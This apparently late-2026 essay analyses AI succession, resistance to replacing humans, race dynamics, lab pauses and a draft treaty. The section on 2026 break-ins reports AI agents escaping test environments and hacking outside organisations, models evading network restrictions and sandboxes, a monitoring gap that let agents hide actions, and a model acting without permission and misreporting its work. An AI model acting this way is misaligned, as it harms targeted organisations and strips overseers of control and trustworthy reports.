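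Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, separates the facts of continuity from the decision to recognise a successor. His main examples are AI systems that developers have retrained or copied, but he states the framework for legal and biological lineages as well. Take some characteristic γ of the original system, such as honesty or the authority to sign contracts. For a modification *f*, Shkrob writes R<sub>f</sub>(γ) for the set of things in the new system that count as compatible descendants of γ. He then follows the set through a series of modifications:

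- if the set is empty at some stage, γ is "dead";
- if it has exactly one member at every stage, γ is "preserved";
- if it is never empty but has several members at some stage, γ is "diluted".

None of this determines which descendant should inherit a status or a right. Shkrob proves that in some cases the structure can't determine it. Suppose a clinic copies Anna's mind onto two identical computers. If swapping the copies changes nothing in the description of the system, any rule that uses only that description must treat them alike. Both inherit Anna's house, or neither does, or the question stays open. If only one may inherit, the rule has to bring in something from outside the description, such as which computer the clinic's records list first. Shkrob compares this to a familiar fact of algebra:

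x² + 1 = (x − i)(x + i).

The two factors are exact mirror images, so no property of the real numbers distinguishes i from −i, and mathematicians choose arbitrarily which one to call "the" square root of −1.

The proof requires exact symmetry, and humanity's possible successors would not be symmetrical. An uploaded person and a language model differ in many ways that could favour one of them. But even if researchers established that a machine had absorbed nearly all human writing and shared most human values, somebody would still have to decide whether this entitled it to succeed humanity. If machines already ran the government, they would be making that decision about themselves.

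Shkrob also allows for mistakes, since people who wrongly refuse to recognise a successor may be able to correct this later by recognising one of its descendants. But once a lineage is dead, no later step in the same history can revive it. For humanity, this is a good reason to recognise an heir too late rather than too early.

### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five possible futures. In the first three, no biological humans are left. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and Bostrom, Hayles and Roden might dispute some of them.

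| Case | Bostrom: capacities | Hayles: changed understanding | Roden: disconnection | Has our species ended? | Ties to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded human minds | Yes, if they stay healthy or think far beyond the human maximum | Doubtful, since uploading treats the mind as separable from the body | Yes, if they can maintain themselves | Yes, with successors | Descent, memory, probably values; consciousness uncertain |
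| Conscious AI trained on human culture | Yes, if a "being" need not start as a human | No humans are left to understand themselves differently | Yes, if it can maintain itself | Yes, with successors | Descent, text, consciousness; values uncertain |
| Unconscious machines running after the last human | Unclear, since they may reason well without appreciating anything | No humans are left to understand themselves differently | Yes, if they maintain themselves; no, if they are running down | Yes; whether they are successors is disputed | Descent, perhaps text |
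| AI-run world with humans kept comfortable | The machines perhaps; the people no | Possibly, whoever is in charge | The machines, if they can do without people | No | Humanity itself survives |
| Humans merged with AI | Yes, once one capacity goes far enough | Yes, if they see themselves as part of a larger system | No, while they depend on human society | Disputed | Potentially all, depending on the merge |

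Human extinction and a post-human world can occur separately. If the last human died and left automatic factories that ran until their parts wore out, our species would be extinct, but by Roden's test nothing posthuman would have replaced it. In the comfortable world, humans survive, but machines have replaced them as decision-makers. Roden's test may not give a clear answer even there, because he writes that posthumans could acquire purposes not set by humans, and these machines might be able to run without us while still doing what we once asked.

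### The dispute over "The Merge"

An AI company's chief executive has recommended the fifth case. In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that humans and machines had already begun to merge, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He thought the merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. He called it "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains, is the small program that prepares a computer for its main program and is then no longer needed.

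Torres replies that the best case is extinction too. A superintelligence can't become a biological human, Torres argues, so the two could form one team only if humans became digital, and digital people would be a different species. As evidence that Altman means this, Torres cites Altman's 2016 interview with The New Yorker, in which he said that in "the full-on-crazy version" people upload their brains into the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." Altman later signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies.

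This shows that uploading appeals to Altman, but not that every merge he has in mind requires it. His essay also lists electrodes and chatbots, and people can work with a machine without being made of the same material as it. Torres accepts in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation) that pacemakers and cochlear implants enhance people without turning them into something else. An electrode that helped someone use an AI could presumably do the same.

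If everyone did upload, Torres would be right about the species. Biologists often define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Roden notes that this definition doesn't apply to things that don't reproduce sexually, so it doesn't support calling uploads *Homo sapiens*. Altman could still be right that people would survive, even though the species had ended, if the mind in the computer is the same person who entered the clinic. But whether an upload is the same person is unresolved, and copying makes the claim harder to defend, because two Annas can't both be the same person as the one who walked in.

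A merge also wouldn't end the species while some people stayed out of it. Torres writes that, according to Altman, those people would be enslaved. But in the interview Altman was describing a future without a merge, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", and he didn't mention people who decline to join one. Torres's worry about access is better founded, because whoever owned the computers could decide who was allowed in and might leave out most of humanity.

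The newsletter Hyperdimensional is more sympathetic to Altman. It presents the fusion of humans and machines as a possible next stage of human evolution, and as one of the breakthroughs people may need to keep their grasp on the world. That may be correct, but evolution doesn't guarantee survival. *Homo habilis*, which belonged to our genus and made stone tools, is extinct.

In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". This is compatible with his essay, because he could describe an uploaded person as an augmented one. Bostrom would call such a person posthuman once a single capacity had been extended far enough, while Torres would object once the biological body was gone. Altman expects the merge to be gradual, and says gradual processes are hard to notice. People who want to stop partway would therefore have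 to agree beforehand on where to stop.

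## Resistance from the public, workers and AI company staff

People who oppose replacing humans with AI, whether as workers, decision-makers or a species, need some way to stop AI companies from doing it. Voters can remove politicians who allow it. Towns can refuse permits for data centres, workers can strike, and AI researchers can resign. How much any of this slows the companies depends largely on how easily they can get the same permission or labour elsewhere.

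### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults considered the pace of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China.

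YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted development to stop completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. It is hard to slow down and stay ahead of a rival that doesn't, so a politician could cite this poll to support either slowing AI development or racing China.

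The best-known demand for a full stop, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is narrower. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Signatories include Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

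The statement would leave companies free to build anything short of superintelligence, which could include machines that replace most workers. It would also allow superintelligence eventually, if scientists and the public come to support it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, announced the statement together with a poll. According to the headline, the poll shows that Americans don't want superintelligence. A campaigning organisation's own poll deserves some caution, though the AP-NORC and CBS results make the finding plausible.

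### Why a majority may not get its way

In 2023, 72% of American voters already wanted slower AI development and 8% wanted it faster, according to a YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Together with AP-NORC's poll, the survey shows that a large majority can hold this view for three years while companies build ever more capable systems. The two polls' wording differs, so they don't show that support has fallen.

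One reason is that few people vote on it. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove votes in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Other polls suggest the issue mattered much more. About a quarter of voters told the AP Voter Poll that AI data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress (KSL, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*). In an NBC exit poll, 56% called data centres and AI a "crucial or major factor" (Truthout, 2026, *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*).

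All three figures could be right, because a voter can choose a candidate mainly over the cost of living and still call data centres a major factor. But a politician who ignores the 64% probably loses only the few voters who would switch sides over AI. They may not know which party to switch to, since few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

The AI industry, by contrast, cares about AI policy more than any other issue. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties, which protects the industry's influence whichever party wins.

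Public opinion on AI can still influence politicians, even though the issue is a low priority for voters. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, so politicians who want to regulate AI have little to fear from voters. The Democrat David Crowley opposed any moratorium on data centres at the start of his campaign for governor of Wisconsin, but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and he won.

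### Refusing the buildings

Opponents of AI can contest data centres locally because data centres, unlike language models, need permits from local officials. In April 2026 the Milwaukee suburb of Port Washington held the first referendum against data centres in the United States (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). Voters approved restrictions by about two to one, but the restrictions covered only future projects, and a large data centre was already planned in the city. By 20 November, voters across the country had favoured limits in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in International Business Times UK (*Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*, 2026).

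Many of the measures only delay construction. Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centres until the end of June 2027, while officials consider permanent rules (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Monterey Park in California went further in June with a ban that future city councils can't overturn. But the developer had already withdrawn in March, according to Governing, so the ban didn't stop an active project.

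Most opponents of data centres have reasons other than preventing humanity's replacement. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the reasons people offered in their own words: 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% utility bills. A developer could address many of these complaints by using less water, making less noise and paying for its own power lines, without training fewer models. Donald Trump has advised towns to bargain for such benefits, saying the companies "have plenty of money."

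The reasons people give may understate their distrust, though. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about anything specific AI did than about a world that felt increasingly out of their control. People who feel that way may reject a data centre even if it is quiet and pays generous taxes.

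### Sanders's moratorium and the pause in Texas

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to slow AI by restricting data centres. In March 2026 he called for an immediate moratorium on building new ones until it was certain that AI did not threaten "the future of humanity", according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. His reason is much closer to the concern about replacement than those of most local campaigns. But the moratorium would cover only new construction, so companies could keep training models in existing data centres, and it wouldn't apply outside the United States.

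Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has also proposed a moratorium (Conti, *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, 2026). After the midterms, Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium (The Week, *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, 2026). The idea has supporters in both parties, but Trump champions data centres and could veto a bill.

Texas tried a pause with a different purpose. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators and the state's grid operator to audit all data centres in the process of connecting to the grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) says that no such project could move forward until the audit was complete. The order affected many plans, since data centres made up about 90% of new power requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor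 Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

According to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026), the order applied to projects in the grid operator's connection process. It did not apply to data centres already running or, presumably, to projects that generated their own electricity and never asked for a connection. The audit covered matters such as electricity, water, tax incentives and the effects on neighbours, but not how the computing power would be used.

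On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to pause permits for data centres. Some construction permits still went through until two campaign groups noticed, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium, and within about two weeks the agency was processing permits again. The grid operator had collected its information but wasn't due to report its full findings until 10 December. SpaceX had meanwhile received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

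The environmental pause lasted less than two months, and Abbott's office could end it by sending a notice. Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised to keep projects paused until lawmakers pass stricter rules. That pause would be harder to end quietly, but the gap between pauses gave companies several weeks to collect permits.

### Stopped or moved?

If the newly elected governors who promised to stop or pause data centre construction do so, they could affect a large share of the capacity that companies plan to build in the United States. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) puts the share in those governors' states at about 40%. Another analysis, which counts only states where the governor-elect plans an immediate halt, puts it at 26%.

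Neither figure is a forecast of how much will go unbuilt. Suppose companies plan 100 equal data centres, 40 of them in states that refuse. If the companies move 30 of the 40 elsewhere and cancel ten, they still build 90, some of them late. (These numbers are invented.)

Some data centre construction seems likely to move elsewhere. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data centre project in Malaysia the day after the election. A project that size takes more than a day to plan, so the vote can't have been the original cause. Stanislav Kazanov, a technology consultant quoted in the same article, thinks the election accelerated a shift already happening. He expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power before they go abroad.

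Kazanov also expects training to move more easily than the computing that answers users' requests, which has to stay fairly close to the users. Training is how companies make more capable models, so local bans may be least effective against the work that matters most to people who oppose data centres in order to prevent humanity's replacement.

On 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. If he imposed it while states kept refusing permits, companies would have far fewer places to build. But he offered no rate or timetable and said he hadn't yet discussed the idea with his team.

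Opposition can also slow companies down by making data centres more expensive to finance. Two days after the election, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 6.4%. Investors expected tighter regulation, though they were also worried about rising borrowing costs. If they demand higher returns for funding data centres, companies will build fewer, even in states that welcome construction.

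### Contracts, strikes and laws on firing

Workers can strike, which works best while employers still need their labour. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days over pay, staffing and AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI could not count as a writer. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which protected jobs more directly than the rules on AI.

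The writers won because studios could not get enough good scripts without them. But the contract didn't ban AI, which writers could use if the studio agreed, and it applied only to companies that had signed it. Audiences can still watch videos that other people make with AI, and if they come to prefer those, the studios will need fewer writers regardless of the contract. The strike also didn't slow the development of AI, because AI companies don't need screenwriters to keep working.

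Workers without a strong union need the law to protect them. In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban keeps a human involved in an important decision, and a manager may notice that the software has confused two employees or counted sick leave as absence. But it doesn't prevent a manager from replacing a whole department with AI. A manager might also technically comply by approving every recommendation in a few seconds, with very little judgement.

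A law banning automation layoffs would go further, but Mamo concedes that it would be difficult to enforce and that it would be hard even to tell when automation had caused a job loss. An employer could blame layoffs on falling sales, or avoid firing anyone by not replacing people who retire, which would leave fewer jobs for young applicants. Younger union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared losing out in this way after spending years and taking on debt to learn a trade.

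Many workers also have mixed feelings about AI. In the CBS poll, more workers expected it to make their own job easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Unions would find it difficult to organise a strike against a tool that most of their members currently find helpful.

### The people who build it

AI companies depend far more on their own researchers than on screenwriters or truck drivers. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of companies building frontier AI published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories. Willison (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as one of them. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before the letter was published.

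The letter's signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't threaten to stop work or ask any company to slow down immediately. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed the letter. OpenAI also endorsed it but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

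This makes the letter more an appeal to governments than an act of resistance to employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives one reason in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. Staff who forced only their own company to slow down might hand the lead to a competitor. It therefore makes sense for them to ask for tools that would apply to everyone, but until someone builds those tools, the letter requires the companies to give up almost nothing.

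In an earlier letter, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure like that put on Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The employees seem to have understood that one company's refusal achieves little if another accepts the work.

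Resigning is a stronger step than signing a letter because the company loses an employee. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic also brought his warnings to a national audience. But researchers who resign often take their skills to a competitor or a new company. Two of the signers, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI, and each co-founded another company that builds advanced AI. When the most worried people leave, those who stay may be less likely to object to the next model.

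AI is making it easier to do without the people who leave. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and 100 of them resign. The remaining 900 can make up the loss if each produces 11% more:

1,000 ÷ 900 = 1.11.

If 500 resigned, each of the others would have to produce twice as much. If AI speeds up a company's progress as much as METR found at Anthropic, the company could probably make up for the loss of 100 average researchers fairly quickly.

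Real researchers aren't equally productive, however, and the most important stages of training still depend on people. A few dozen people who understand those stages might delay a new model more by leaving together than several hundred of their colleagues could. They would have to agree among themselves, and probably with their counterparts at other companies, because otherwise a competitor could hire them. They may not have long to do this, given how quickly Claude is taking on Anthropic's research work.

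## Pauses, laws and treaties

The prisoner's dilemma behind the staff letter also applies to the companies, because each may keep going even if all of them would prefer to stop.

### Why a developer that wants to stop may keep going

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

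A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or the other is. Suppose both start at *s* = 0.5, and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ μ = 0.02. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so its expected gain is:

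0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is:

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

The gain is twice the cost, so the team cuts its safety, and its rival does the same for the same reason. They stop only when the gain has shrunk to match the cost, which happens at:

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*) = 0.5 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.25.

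This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 75%. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At 0.25, both choose total safety. With five teams and enmity back at 1, the chance of disaster is 90%.

Both teams would gain from an agreement to maintain total safety, since each would expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.125 in the race. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.75 would win seven times out of eight and expect 0.66, while the team that kept the agreement would expect 0.125. So each team needs a way to check what the other is doing.

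More knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 83% if each team learns both teams' capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level at its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Enmity may be high in practice. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. A government that believed this would have good reason to see its main rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. People who hold this doctrine also assume that the builders could control the superintelligence, so they would see less danger in hurrying.

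The model is deliberately simple. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it gives every team the same level of enmity and calculates the equilibrium without following the race over time. It also leaves out government, and a commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race* suggested adding a regulator. Another comment there suggests that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. If so, some precautions also help a team build an effective AI, and the model exaggerates how many a team would give up.

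The teams in the model also cannot choose to stop. Even two perfectly careful teams end up building the AI, which counts as a success if it is profitable and causes no disaster. Such an AI could still replace most workers and perhaps decision-makers.

### The break-ins and pauses of 2026

In mid-July 2026, an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Both companies then paused some of their work.

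OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let projects resume one at a time. On 7 August, it said that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, and paused some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause had ended, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold (Help Net Security, 2026, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*).

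OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training offline got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then began a broader pause, stopping all training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

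OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that escaped. In tests, Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers but doesn't stop the company from training the next one.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

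| Company | What stopped | How long | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes, by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Presumably |
| OpenAI | All training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
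| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported in September | Not by the end of September |

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, because OpenAI stopped without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). The precautions were also a burden on OpenAI. Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and that the stricter security caused significant delays.

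But a few weeks is a short time to stop, even in a close race. The company also had selfish reasons to act, since agents that break into other firms can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses show that a developer will stop briefly to repair its own security, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would stop for years because its machines might replace people.

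OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The Financial Times had reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026)).

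The September escape was an early test of OpenAI's new rules. Under those rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Mint reports that the alert came after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. The software sent the alert on time, but staff seem to have been slow to act on it.

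### Promises that depend on the lead

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This closely matches what the race model predicts for teams that know each other's strength. A leader that is 0.4 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.4, and if its lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety level also falls to 0.1. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a careful company that falls behind has less influence over what the others do. But its policy now gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is probably also when every company is most tempted to take risks.

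In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could make it easier to check later promises, which the two teams in the model could not do. But neither company agreed to limit its speed, and coordinating pace requires the cooperation of competitors, who may not want it.

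### Who could order a stop

The best-known American measure is the White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. If an auditor found that a training run was dangerous and told the company's board, the board could still continue the run.

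Trump promised on the same day never to "stifle" AI. Congress could pass a bill giving a federal agency the power to stop a training run, but he could veto it. A mandatory American pause is therefore unlikely while he holds that view.

The European Union has much stronger powers, though they mostly concern sales. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission can demand documents, test such a model, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw the model from the European market. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. The Commission could therefore make a training run in Texas much less profitable, but it probably couldn't order the company to stop.

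On 25 September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. This gives neither country power over the other's companies, but it might lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity and could lead to an agreement that does have legal force.

The accord, the AI Act and the dialogue do not give any government clear legal power to halt a training run. The most detailed treaty proposal so far would give that power to an international body.

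### A draft treaty

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that this could take decades. The United States and China would sign first and run the agreement through an Executive Council, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its limits on training:

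- a developer needs approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP;
- nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training;
- nobody may train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The last limit is a tenth of the European threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the limit about fourfold. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

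Inspectors can't see a calculation from outside, so the draft relies on controlling chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Countries would also have to find the chips they already have and move any group equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

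Some rough arithmetic shows why the draft uses such a small number. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it sustains half of that, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds.

A thousand hidden chips would need only 23 days, so one secret warehouse could defeat the agreement, although a few private machines don't matter much under the present limit.

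Better algorithms would weaken the limit even if nobody hid any chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years 16 chips could do what once took 432. To keep the same protection, the threshold for monitoring would have to fall from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip (16 ÷ 27), and inspectors would soon have to check home computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without the restriction their limits on computing would gradually stop working.

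Before a large permitted run, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would then monitor the run and could pause it. Countries could also request inspections at short notice, protect whistleblowers and use their own spies.

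If someone broke the rules, the Council could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could launch a narrow cyber or military attack. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could take away its means of building superintelligence.

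MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests they first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials, and only later agree to limits on training. The US–China dialogue fits near the beginning of this sequence.

### Cheating, concentrated power and lost benefits

Cheating is the most obvious problem. A country could hide chips or researchers, or leave the agreement and race ahead with the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving existing chips in place shortens the warning other countries would get. Destroying the chips might give the world a decade's warning, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

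The Council approves inspections at short notice and acts only by unanimous consent, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own facility. Each country's spies offer some protection, since a government could act on their evidence, but doing so would bring the two countries closer to the military confrontation the agreement is supposed to prevent.

The draft is also out of date in an important way. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone trained an AI that could automate much of AI research or cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, limiting training isn't enough, and inspectors also have to control how people use the model. The researchers expect this to be more invasive. OpenAI has since trained a model that it classifies as "Critical" for hacking, and METR credits AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so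 a treaty signed now would probably need the more invasive rules.

Critics also worry that these powers could help a dictator, because governments would know where all the important chips are and what thousands of researchers are working on. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controls the first superintelligence, possibly only one to ten people, might dominate everyone else. This reply is more useful to someone who expects people to control such a machine than to someone who shares the main fear behind the treaty, that nobody could control it. The draft also gives two governments a veto over decisions that affect everyone. Garrison Lovely objected to a few technologists making that kind of decision, and citizens of other countries could object to the veto on similar grounds.

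The benefits that people would lose are harder to estimate. The draft allows specialised AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models that are safe, but they would give up whatever more capable general models might have discovered. Suppose a twenty-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved 500,000 lives a year (an invented figure). The delay would result in 10 million deaths, or 0.125% of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be worth it if it cut the probability of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points.

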